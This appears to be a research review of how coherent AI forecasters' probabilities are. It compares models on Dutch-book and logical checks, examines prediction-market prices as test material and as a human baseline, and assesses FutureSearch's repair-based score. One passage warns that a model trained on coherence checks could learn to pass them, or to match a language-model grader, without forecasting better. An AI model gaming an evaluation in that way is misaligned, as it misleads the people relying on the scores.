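GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent on these questions than the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it as their main model because it looked especially coherent in trial runs, but those runs used other data, so the choice doesn't explain its low score in the main test.

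Experiments with GPT-OSS-120B examined what makes forecasts less coherent. Adding questions about two stocks at once raised the profit by 0.24 cents, which was more than the entire one-day average, but part of that rise is expected because the set of questions is larger. Compared with dispersed sets of the same size, linked sets raised the profit by 0.10 cents for two stocks and 0.21 cents for two days.

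In the two-day version, a linked set included both questions about one range for the first day's return: whether the return would fall in that range on both days, and whether it would do so only on the first day.

It is harder to tell whether incoherence grows as the forecast covers more days, because the prompt always stated how many days to consider, and this affected even answers about the first day. Forecasts for the next day were significantly more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two. Andrews and Sarkar therefore recommend comparing sets of questions only when they cover the same number of days.

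They also asked about a single day's return several years ahead, for which no outcomes exist yet.

| Day of the return | Average profit per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.21 cents | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| In two years | 0.80 cents | 0.64 to 0.99 |
| In five years | 0.70 cents | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| In ten years | 0.77 cents | 0.60 to 0.96 |

Incoherence was three to four times as high for stock returns on distant days as for the next day's return, but it didn't increase between two years out and ten. The longer wait may not be the cause, because the prompts for distant days were more complicated. They had to specify that the question was about one day's return and tell the model to assume the stock was still trading. These were also unusual long-range questions, because a reasonable forecast of one day's return in 2035 may look much like a forecast for tomorrow,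 whereas a question about a war or an election in ten years requires a forecaster to think about how the world will change.

### The newest models and hidden causes

In October 2026, Potash tested seven models, the newest in any of these studies, on the law of total probability. In one type of problem, the model read several sources' reports about a claim and each source's record of past accuracy. The model had to infer from a particular source's record whether that source was careful, which was the hidden cause. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

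| Model | Average gap in log-odds | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The first two models were significantly more coherent than the last three, but not distinguishable from each other. Their gaps were 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, and half of the gaps were at most 0.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Longer reasoning did not go with better coherence. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

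The gaps varied widely between problems. One set of problems used fictional claims, each true only if all its parts were true. On the other problems, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055 when the text supplied every probability. The gaps were largest on the fictional claims when the text described the probabilities only in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Near 50%, those gaps would be 16 and 19 percentage points. The same two models had gaps of only 0.075 and 0.110 when they diagnosed a fault from a verbal description, so the use of words alone was not the main difficulty.

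All seven models nearly always passed the simplest checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its opposite added up to 1, but they were given all the relevant evidence.

### GPT-5.1 with web search

Yuan and colleagues tested a more realistic system in which GPT-5.1 searched the news before each forecast. They used 1,587 base questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. Prediction markets supplied 243 of these and statistical databases supplied 1,344, but the two groups had equal weight in the averages.

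Their errors for negation pairs and partitions are squared. If the forecasts in a group add up to 1.2 instead of 1, the error is 0.2² = 0.04. The average negation error of 0.047 therefore corresponds to a gap of √0.047, or about 22 percentage points. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so most gaps could have been much smaller than this. For example, a forecaster with a gap of 90 points on one pair in twenty and 8 points on the rest would also score 0.047.

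| Questions | Typical gap, negation pairs | Typical gap, partitions |
|---|---|---|
| From prediction markets | 28 points | 35 points |
| From statistical databases | 13 points | 57 points |

The score for nested events is the average, without squaring, of how far each event's forecast exceeds the forecast for the next broader event, counting 0 if the order is correct. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.30 chance of winning by at least 10%, 0.28 by at least 5%, and 0.45 by at least 1%. The first comparison scores 0.02 and the second 0, for an average of 0.01. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.019, or about 2 percentage points per comparison.

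Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts for each question reduced the squared error by 76% for negation pairs but by only 21% for partitions. If the runs were independent, averaging ten would remove 90% of the error due to noise and none of the persistent error. Noise would then account for about 85% of the negation error (0.76 / 0.9) and about a quarter of the partition error.

### Do leading forecasters fail simple checks?

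FutureSearch wrote in 2026 that leading forecasting agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright, and that such checks catch only very bad forecasters. Other studies found failure rates near 50%, which appears to conflict with this. FutureSearch gives no failure rate or threshold, but several differences between the studies explain much of the conflict.

The threshold for counting a violation matters most. Suppose the totals of a forecaster's negation pairs are normally distributed around 100%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Almost every pair fails if the tester counts any deviation, as Filbry and colleagues did when they found violations in over half of their scenarios. About 32% fail with a threshold of 10 points, which is close to the one Paleka and colleagues used for forecasts near 50%. Only 5% fail with the 20-point threshold of Fluri and colleagues, and 0.3%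 with a threshold of 30 points. FutureSearch could therefore call this forecaster's outright failures rare, while Paleka and colleagues could call the same forecasts inconsistent.

How incoherent a model appears also depends on which rule is tested. FutureSearch mentions negation and implication, and implication is one of the easiest rules to satisfy. GPT-4o failed it only 7% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5.1's violations on nested events were small on average. Partitions and rules that link several events are harder to satisfy.

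FutureSearch also tested more elaborate systems, agents that use models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and spend several minutes reading dozens of pages for each forecast. Thorough research might bring separate forecasts closer together by leading them to the same evidence. But web search alone doesn't guarantee this, since GPT-5.1 made large negation errors even with search. Running each question in a separate session can't explain the difference, because FutureSearch does that too.

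FutureSearch's remark is therefore plausible for large violations of simple rules by the newest models. But it doesn't necessarily apply to every forecaster that can search the web, and an agent that passes these checks may still give incoherent probabilities across all the candidates in an election.

### Comparing results across years

Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable, because all the models answered the same questions. In such comparisons, GPT-4 was more coherent than GPT-3.5-turbo on three of four checks, and GPT-6.1 Sol was more coherent than Claude Haiku 5.5 on Potash's problems.

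Failure rates from different studies can't be compared directly. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs in 2023, and o1-mini failed 58% in 2024, but the GPT-4 figure was based on a threshold about twice as high and on the median of several answers. Scores in different units, such as GPT-5.1's error of 0.047 and GPT-OSS-120B's profit of 0.002, can't be compared either.

Negation is the only check for which most of these results can be converted to a common unit, the average gap in percentage points. Some studies report only enough to put an upper or lower bound on this average. For instance, a Dutch-book profit of 0.002 means that no negation pair in the set has a gap of more than 0.4 points. If a model's totals for negation pairs are 6 points too high on average, the average gap is at least 6 points.

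| Model and year of study | Questions | Average negation gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | Forecasting questions for 2025 or later | 34 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | The same questions | 10 |
| o1-mini, 2024 | Forecasting platforms | at most 19 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Questions for 2028 | at most 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2026 | Invented scenarios | at least 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2026 | Stock returns | at most 0.4 |
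| Mistral Small 3.2, 2026 | Stock returns | at most 40 |
| GPT-5.1 with search, 2026 | Prediction markets | at most 28 |

The table shows no clear trend over time. The two results for GPT-OSS-120B differ by a factor of at least 15. The stock prompts gave the model 60 past returns it could calculate its answers from, while the invented scenarios gave it no such data. A difference this large could easily hide several years of progress or be mistaken for it. To measure progress, a tester would have to give old and new models the same questions and prompts and score them the same way. The 2028 test set by Paleka and colleagues would allow this if the tester removed the questions whose answers the newer models could already know.

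## Related prediction markets as test material and as a yardstick

Prediction markets contain large groups of related forecasts made by people betting real money. Each contract works like a $1 ticket in a Dutch book, so its price is a rough probability. A tester can therefore score prices with the same checks used on a language model's answers. The two largest markets are Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange.

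### Families of related contracts

These markets often list several contracts whose prices should obey a rule of probability:

- **Candidates in one race.** These form a partition, so the prices should add up to $1.
- **Successive deadlines.** The price shouldn't fall as the deadline moves later.
- **Rising thresholds.** A contract on a basketball team winning by at least two points should cost no more than one on the team winning.
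- **Several results at once.** A parlay pays only if all of its events happen, so the bounds on "and" apply to its price.
- **One event on two platforms.** The prices should match if the platforms apply the same rules.

Polymarket listed 63 deadlines in 2026 for a United States strike on Iran. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports three of the prices from 21 February, a week before the strike: 0.20 for a strike by 28 February, 0.63 by 31 March and 0.75 by 31 December. The prices rise with later deadlines, as coherence requires. They also imply that if a strike came by 31 December, there was about a 27% chance (0.20 / 0.75) that it would come by 28 February. A tester could ask a model for this conditional probability and for the probabilities of a strike by each of the two dates, then check whether the three satisfy the product rule.

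### An apparent gap with no profit in it

An exchange shows two prices for a contract. The bid is the most that anyone currently offers to pay, and the ask is the least that anyone will accept. Kalshi also charges a fee. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), the fee for trading C contracts at price p is 0.07 × C × p × (1 − p), rounded up. Suppose three candidates are running and one must win:

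| Candidate | Bid | Midpoint | Ask | Fee for buying 100 at the ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | $1.75 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | $1.50 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | $1.08 |
| Total | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | $4.33 |

The midpoints add up to only 0.96, but a trader couldn't profit by buying or selling contracts on every candidate. Buying 100 of each would cost $99 at the asks plus $4.33 in fees and return $100, for a loss of $3.33. Selling 100 of each at the bids would bring in $93 and require a $100 payout.

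These prices don't show that anyone's beliefs are incoherent. Someone who thought the candidates' chances were 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, which add up to 1, would find no trade worth making after fees. A score based on the midpoints of these prices would still count them as a violation, with a Dutch-book profit of 1.3 cents per dollar staked.

With nested events, the trader buys the broader contract and bets against the narrower one. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Republican winning the 2028 presidential election and J.D. Vance winning it. "Yes" on a Republican and "no" on Vance together always pay at least $1, so the trader profits if the pair costs less than $1, including fees.

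### How incoherent real markets are

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studied Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Of 1,578 markets with several outcomes, 662 had incoherent prices at some point. The paper estimates that users made about $40 million from incoherent prices. Roughly $10.6 million came from inconsistent prices for "yes" and "no" on the same contract, $29 million from inconsistent prices across the outcomes of a single market, and only $95,000 from inconsistent prices between logically related markets.

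These sums depend on a generous definition, because the researchers combined trades that a user made within about an hour. A user might buy "yes" at 60 cents and, after good news, buy "no" at 30 cents half an hour later. The pair costs 90 cents and pays $1, but the prices may have been coherent throughout, and the user took a risk between the two trades.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter criteria to the same year and found only $291,424. They counted trades only if the trader assembled a complete set of outcomes within ten minutes, or bought contracts within about ten seconds of exchanging them through a Polymarket conversion tool. They also excluded gaps between "yes" and "no" on one contract, so the comparable figure in the earlier study is the $29 million, about a hundred times as much.

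They had good reason to leave those gaps out, because on Polymarket an offer to buy "yes" at 40 cents is automatically an offer to sell "no" at 60 cents, so the two prices can't become inconsistent. In a week of data from May 2026, containing 308 million messages, the researchers found 20 mismatches and attributed them to the data feed.

Prices were also nearly always in the right order across deadlines. Fan and colleagues grouped 1,551 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts into 338 series of deadlines. They had usable prices for 282 series and compared those prices once a day. The contract with the later deadline was more than 2 cents cheaper than the one with the earlier deadline in only 0.6% of the 12,573 daily comparisons.

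Related prices are inconsistent more often when events move fast. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, compared contracts on the winner and the winning margin for 173 professional basketball games. Prices allowed a sure profit about 0.18% of the time during games and 0.003% of the time before them. They found 290 opportunities in a month, and those during games lasted a median of 16 seconds. A trader who put at most $100 into each opportunity would have made $559.59 in total.

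Parlays show a more persistent pattern. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi parlays on different games cost more than the product of the prices of their parts, and that the excess grew with the number of parts. For example, if two teams each have a price of 0.50, the parlay might cost 0.30 instead of 0.25. A price of 0.30 passes the check on "and", which allows anything from 0 to 0.50. It is incoherent only if we also assume that the games are independent. Moshrefi attributes the excess to a markup on parlays, because the prices of the separate games were accurate.

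The largest lasting price gaps are between platforms. Gebele and Matthes examined 102,275 events on ten platforms and found that about 6% had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform. Even for the most heavily traded of these, prices were typically inconsistent by 2% to 4% after trading costs. Before election night in 2024, the gap between Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for a Trump victory averaged about 3 cents and sometimes reached 7.

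### Why gaps persist

Small gaps can last because fees and the difference between bid and ask would use up the profit from trading on them, as in the election example. Larger gaps can last because the trader's money is locked up until the event settles. A set of contracts that costs 97 cents and pays $1 returns 3.1%. This is attractive if the event settles next week, but over two years it is only about 1.5% a year, and a safe bond may well return more. For this reason, even a claim that is practically certain can trade below $1. *Price Discovery at the Boundary of Contractual Decidability* (2026) adds that settlement can be contested or delayed.

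Polymarket's conversion tool lets us see how much locked capital matters. If the prices of five candidates in a race add up to more than $1, a trader can buy "no" on all five. Four of these will pay $1 each, so the set is worth $4, and the tool pays this immediately. If the prices add up to less than $1, the trader buys "yes" on all five and has to wait for the result. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 36 episodes in which the sum was too high and 2,098 in which it was too low, after fees.

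Thin trading limits what anyone can earn by correcting a price. In 77% of the basketball opportunities, Cheng and colleagues could not have spent their full $100, and about 15 contracts were available on average. If a contract rarely trades, its last price may also be out of date, which can create an apparent price gap that no one could have traded on.

Platforms also settle similar contracts by different rules. In 2024, Polymarket relied on media organisations to call the presidential election, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. For the highest temperature in New York, Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport.

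Prediction markets can resolve a question differently even when they word it the same way. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket decided that it was, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. A trader who held "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket, which seemed a safe pair, would have lost the Polymarket bet and won nothing on Kalshi.

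### Contract families as tuples

A tester can use contract families as ready-made tuples for an AI forecaster. The exchange has already written the criteria, and contracts in one family usually share a template, which let Fan and colleagues identify series of deadlines by removing the date from each question. The contracts also resolve eventually, so the tester can later compare coherence with accuracy.

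The tester still has to check the logical relations between the markets. Polymarket's market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship allowed only one winner, but the event ended with two. A forecaster that foresaw this possibility could reasonably have given the players probabilities of winning that added up to more than 1.

Market families mostly test partitions and nested events. Parlays supply some conjunctions, but testers will usually have to write their own conditional questions. Sports and elections dominate the questions, so a good result on them may not carry over to other subjects.

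### Markets as a human baseline

Prices in related prediction markets can show how coherent people's forecasts are on the questions put to a model. The tester records the prices of all the related markets at the same moment, asks the model the same questions, and scores both sets of forecasts in the same way. The midpoint between the bid and ask prices is the closest equivalent to a model's single probability. The tester should also report which coherence violations in the market prices remain after accounting for the bid-ask spread and fees, since traders have no incentive to correct the others.

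We learn almost nothing about traders from negation checks on market prices, because the shared order book keeps Yes and No prices consistent. Deadline checks are more informative. They test implication, since an event that happens by an earlier deadline has also happened by a later one. Polymarket's prices violated this order by more than 2 points in only 0.6% of daily comparisons. GPT-4o did much worse on a different set of questions, failing 7% of implication checks even though a reversal of nearly 10 points could pass.

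This comparison favours the market in one respect, because traders can see all the deadlines on one page, while GPT-4o answered each question separately. Market prices are a fairer baseline for a model that is asked all the questions together. The comparison should also cover similar periods, because the 662 Polymarket markets with a gap at some point had months in which to develop one, whereas a model usually answers each question once.

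### Finding related contracts and inconsistent prices

A tester can also ask an AI system to find the related contracts. Saguillo and colleagues gave this task to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. The model labelled 1,576 pairs as dependent. A program then kept the 374 pairs for which the model's answers implied a possible arbitrage, and a manual check left 13. Many of the false positives were pairs with a weaker connection, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency. In others, the model treated different contests as the same, such as the Senate and House elections.

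Gebele and Matthes had more success by narrowing the search first. For each contract, they selected the 20 most similar descriptions on other platforms and had a language model compare the settlement rules. Fewer than 2% of the unrelated pairs passed this check. But both the human annotator and the automated system misjudged the New York temperature contracts.

*Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025) tests the relationships it discovers by checking whether the contracts' prices move together. The correlation between price changes was 0.071 higher for linked contracts than for other pairs on the same topic. This supports the links as a group but can't establish a logical relationship, since contracts on a war and on the price of oil may also move together.

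A fuller test would give the system the rules, bids, asks and fees for many contracts and have it list every trade with a guaranteed profit. The tester should include cases like the three-candidate election, where the right answer is not to trade, and count false alarms as well as missed opportunities.

### What existing benchmarks measure

The main benchmarks based on these markets don't measure coherence. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) collected 38,666 Polymarket markets in February 2026 and had seven models choose bets on the resolved markets with enough data. It scored how often the models picked the right side and how much money their bets would have made, but did not use the Brier score. Two models made a profit, with returns of 17.6% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and 6.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

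The results can't easily be turned into a coherence test either, because models could skip any event and the benchmark discarded decisions with a stated confidence below 0.6. If a model gave three candidates chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the benchmark would discard all three forecasts.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which measures accuracy and calibration. Five models answered 300 Kalshi questions, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a forecaster that always gave the overall frequency of "yes". To avoid repetition, Nel kept at most two questions from each series of contracts, which removed most of the families of related questions that a coherence test needs.

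Trading returns are a poor substitute for a coherence score. A model with contradictory forecasts can make money from one correct bet on a long shot, and a coherent model can lose money because its forecasts are wrong. Even if the task is only to exploit incoherent prices, profit depends on speed and on how many contracts are for sale. An agent that spends several minutes on each question would miss most of the basketball opportunities, even if its logic were sound.

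### Copied prices

A model that is given market prices can produce coherent forecasts by copying them. PolyBench includes current prices in its prompts, as does *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which ranks models by profit. One LiveTradeBench prompt gives prices of 0.05 for a US recession in 2025 and 0.93 against it. A model could repeat both numbers without analyzing the economy, and its probabilities would sum to 0.98, close to the correct total of 1.

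A tester who wants to know whether a model's own forecasts are consistent with each other should remove market prices from the information it receives, although using them is sensible when the aim is an accurate forecast. If the model can search the web, blocking the exchanges' websites isn't enough, because news reports quote the odds. In January 2026, for example, Dow Jones announced that it would display Polymarket prices in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*.

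A tester who can't remove every price can check how much the model relies on them. For example, the tester can supply two versions of the saved search results, one with the real prices and one with some prices changed to contradict each other. If the model's forecasts become incoherent in the same places, it was probably copying the prices.

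## Checking whether forecasts are plausible together when no law of probability is broken

A set of forecasts can pass every coherence check and still be implausible together. FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance on Russia invading Austria. Austria is one of those countries, so coherence requires only that its probability not exceed 8%. Both forecasts fit a single distribution, with 7% for an invasion that includes Austria, 1% for one that doesn't, and 92% for no invasion, so the linear program would find no Dutch book.

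The same distribution also implies a conditional forecast:

F(Austria | any such invasion) = 0.07 / 0.08 = 0.875

The agent's forecasts imply an 87.5% chance that if Russia invades any other European country, it will invade Austria. Austria doesn't border Russia, and an army travelling by land would have to cross other European countries to reach it. An agent could easily produce these two forecasts if it considered each question in isolation and gave a similar low probability to anything that sounded unlikely. FutureSearch would correct them by raising the first forecast a little and lowering the second a lot.

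### Scoring by repair

FutureSearch uses a language model to look for forecasts that are implausible together even though they break no law of probability. According to its *Does each forecaster hold one world model?*, the procedure groups related questions into themes, compares an agent's forecasts on each theme with a single "house view", and revises the forecasts that don't fit.

FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* traces the idea to the cross-impact matrices that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer built at the RAND research institute in 1966. Each cell of a matrix records how one event would change the probability of another. Experts filled in the cells by hand, and a matrix of 100 events has 9,900 cells.

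An agent's score is the total number of percentage points by which the review changes its forecasts, divided by the number of questions. If the review changed one forecast from 8% to 9% and another from 7% to 0.5%, the total would be 7.5 points, or 3.75 per question. Lower scores are better. Most questions in FutureSearch's test had no related questions, so the review did not change their forecasts. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents that answered the same set of questions.

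The test used BTF-3, FutureSearch's backtesting benchmark. The review went through the forecasts in date order, and each repair could use only questions the agent could already have seen. In eight revisions, the reviewing model recorded a different number from the one its reasoning had reached, usually just that number's first digit. FutureSearch corrected these by hand or script to match the reasoning.

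### Results for nine agents

On the 1,430 yes-or-no questions that all nine agents answered, the review moved Claude Opus 5's forecasts the least, by 0.96 points per question, and Claude Sonnet 5's the most, by 2.04. Opus 5 was also the most accurate agent and Sonnet 5 the least. Ranking all nine agents by how little their forecasts moved gave a similar order to ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

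Much of this correlation comes from the two agents at the ends. Among the other seven it is 0.68, and a random ordering of seven agents would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The agents also aren't fully independent, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each appear more than once with different settings or software. FutureSearch argues that we should look at which differences each measure can detect instead of testing for an exact ranking, because several agents are too close in accuracy to rank.

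The number of points moved differed significantly in 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score. It separated Sonnet 5 from all eight others, while the Brier score couldn't separate the bottom two. One likely reason is that luck in the outcomes affects the Brier score but not the number of points moved. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* makes the similar point that comparing people's forecasts with those of their peers can be less noisy than comparing them with outcomes. Less noise makes differences between forecasters easier to detect, but those differences may not be in accuracy.

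The repaired forecasts had better Brier scores for every agent, though five of the nine improvements could be chance:

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 with its developer's agent software | 0.0017 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with its developer's agent software | 0.0014 | No |
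| Three other agents | 0.0003 to 0.0014 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0003 | No |

The forecasts that the review changed improved by 0.0048 on average, which implies that the review changed roughly a third of all forecasts. Agents whose forecasts moved more tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

These improvements are small compared with the differences between the best and worst agents. On a larger set of 2,015 yes-or-no questions, FutureSearch reports Brier scores of 0.116 for Opus 5 and 0.139 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's improvement of 0.0031 is about an eighth of that gap. The combinations the reviewer could repair therefore explain little of why Sonnet 5 is less accurate, although they may result from the same weaknesses.

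The significance tests may also overstate the significance of the results. FutureSearch resamples individual questions, according to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). But if the house view on a war is wrong, the review can move every forecast about that war in the wrong direction, so resampling whole themes would be safer.

An earlier version of *The shared world model behind every forecast* covered eight agents and reported improvements of 0.0008 to 0.0021, two of them significant. Adding one agent can't have extended that range at both ends, so something else must have changed between the two analyses.

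### Incoherence or disagreement with the reviewer

The score is hard to interpret because the reviewing model has its own knowledge of the world. Suppose an agent puts the chance of Russia invading any European country other than Ukraine at 2%, Estonia at 1% and Poland at 0.5%. A reviewer that thinks war is three times as likely might change these forecasts to 6%, 3% and 1.5%, an average change of 2.3 points per question. The agent would then score worse than Sonnet 5's average, even though its forecasts fit together well.

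If an event's true probability is p, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so if the reviewer's probabilities are close to the true ones, an agent's distance from the reviewer almost directly measures its inaccuracy. The score would then correlate with accuracy, the repairs would improve the forecasts, and the agents that moved most would tend to improve most. FutureSearch found all three results, but they could have occurred even if every agent's forecasts had fitted together perfectly.

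Research on human forecasters supports this alternative explanation. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that comparing a person's forecasts with other people's gives a valid and reliable estimate of that person's forecasting talent, and that this estimate can be made as soon as the forecasts are in.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, and it improved the Brier score by 9.3% when it could see related questions. As a control, they tested a version that saw ten runs of the same question and no related ones, which improved the score by 8.9%. The difference was not significant. Most of the accuracy gain could therefore come from reviewing the forecaster's reasoning without comparing its answers to different questions. However, their model had learned from resolved questions, so the result may not apply to FutureSearch's reviewer.

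The source of the house view also affects what the score measures. If the reviewer compares all nine agents with the same view, the score mainly measures how far each agent's forecasts are from that view. It comes closer to measuring whether an agent's forecasts are consistent with each other if the reviewer builds a separate view from each agent's own forecasts.

Several experiments could help distinguish the two explanations:

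| Experiment | If the score measures incoherence | If it measures disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Group unrelated questions at random | The reviewer moves far fewer points | It moves about as many points |
| Use a reviewer that is a poor forecaster | The score still tracks accuracy | The correlation falls |
| Combine answers from two equally accurate agents within each theme | The mixture needs more repair than either agent | It needs about the average of the two |
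| Have the reviewer make its own forecasts first | Points moved predict accuracy better than distance from those forecasts alone | They add nothing to that distance |

FutureSearch says that noticing the problem with Austria takes no forecasting talent, so a weak reviewer should be able to notice it. The mixture would be easy to test because the forecasts already exist. In both the random grouping and the mixture, the reviewer should see only the questions and probabilities. Otherwise, an agent's research on one question about a war could give the reviewer facts that help with the others, and the repairs would reflect shared information as well as coherence.

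Without such experiments, it is safer to treat the score as one model's judgment of a set of forecasts than as a measure of incoherence.

### The company's interest and a late training cutoff

FutureSearch sells forecasts, and its *World Modeling* says the review is on by default in its product. The company also built the benchmark it used to measure the improvements, and acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it keeps using for development. It relies on outside tournaments as a further test, and its forecaster ranks second of 284 in Metaculus's Summer 2026 bot tournament. That ranking is good evidence for the whole system but doesn't isolate the effect of the review.

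Claude Opus 5 has a reported training cutoff of May 2026, and the questions' forecast dates fall in late April and May. Its training data might therefore include some of the outcomes, which could improve the model's accuracy and consistency.

FutureSearch looked for signs of this and found no leakage. Opus 5 answered none of five questions about events in May 2026, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff, and it made fewer nearly certain forecasts than most of them. But the company can't rule out that knowing more recent news improved the model's research. Without Opus 5, the rank correlation for the other eight agents is 0.79.

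The reviewer needs the same scrutiny, because working in date order keeps later questions out of a repair but can't remove what the reviewing model learned in training. A tester should choose a reviewer whose training ended before the first forecast date.

### Plausible together and still wrong

FutureSearch argues that a set of forecasts is unlikely to be consistent but wrong, because each forecast would have to be defensible alone while all were wrong in a coordinated way. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, described producing such a set by accident in *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk. After the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, Schwarz modelled the situation with 33 linked forecasts. Practically all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners did, but everyone regained it at the same time.

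A reviewer checking those forecasts against each other would have had no reason to object to the assumption they shared. If one forecast had disagreed with the other 32, the reviewer might have changed it to match them, although it would have been the only correct one.

### Letting the forecaster judge itself

Paleka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an advanced language model could grade whether forecasts "make sense taken together". The grader could mark a group of forecasts as implausible without giving its own probabilities, so the score wouldn't directly measure how far they were from the grader's forecasts. Its judgments would still depend on the information it had.

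They also warn that a model trained to pass coherence checks could learn to do so without forecasting better. Using a language model as the grader adds another risk, because the forecaster could learn to match the grader's judgments, whereas the rules of probability are the same no matter who applies them.

A tester can rely less on the grader's opinions by turning an implausible combination of forecasts into a logical check. In the Austrian example, a model could calculate the implied conditional probability of 87.5% and flag it as suspicious. The tester would then ask the original agent, in a new session, how likely Russia is to invade Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine. If the agent answers 2%, the product rule requires a forecast of 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016 for Austria, but the agent gave 0.07. The arbitrage score is 0.052, about five times the threshold for a violation.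 If the agent instead answers 87.5%, its forecasts are coherent, and the tester has confirmed that it assigns a strangely large share of the invasion risk to Austria.

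## Whether coherence scores predict accuracy

People who test a forecaster's coherence usually hope to learn something about its accuracy. They could be hoping for any of three things, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others:

- More coherent forecasters are more accurate. If so, a tester can use coherence to choose a forecaster.
- A forecaster is more accurate on the questions where it is more coherent. If so, a user can tell which of its forecasts to trust.
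- Coherence carries information about accuracy that general ability doesn't. If not, a tester could skip the coherence test and pick the model with the best results on ordinary benchmarks.

Research on language models has mostly compared forecasters with each other, so it bears mainly on whether the more coherent ones are more accurate.

### Correlations for ten checks

Paleka and colleagues gave each forecaster a coherence score and a Brier score, on questions from forecasting platforms and again on questions from news articles. The 15 forecasters came from nine model versions, six of which were tested both answering directly and reasoning first. The researchers left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything, because including very bad forecasters would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis. This removed at least the direct version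 of Llama 3.1 8B, so at most 14 remained.

Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage, platform | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, platform | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Product rule, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
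| Bounds on "and" | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not-P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Bounds on "or" | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
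| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Scores on the two product rules predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but negation scores did not. On the news questions, forecasters with worse negation scores tended to be slightly more accurate.

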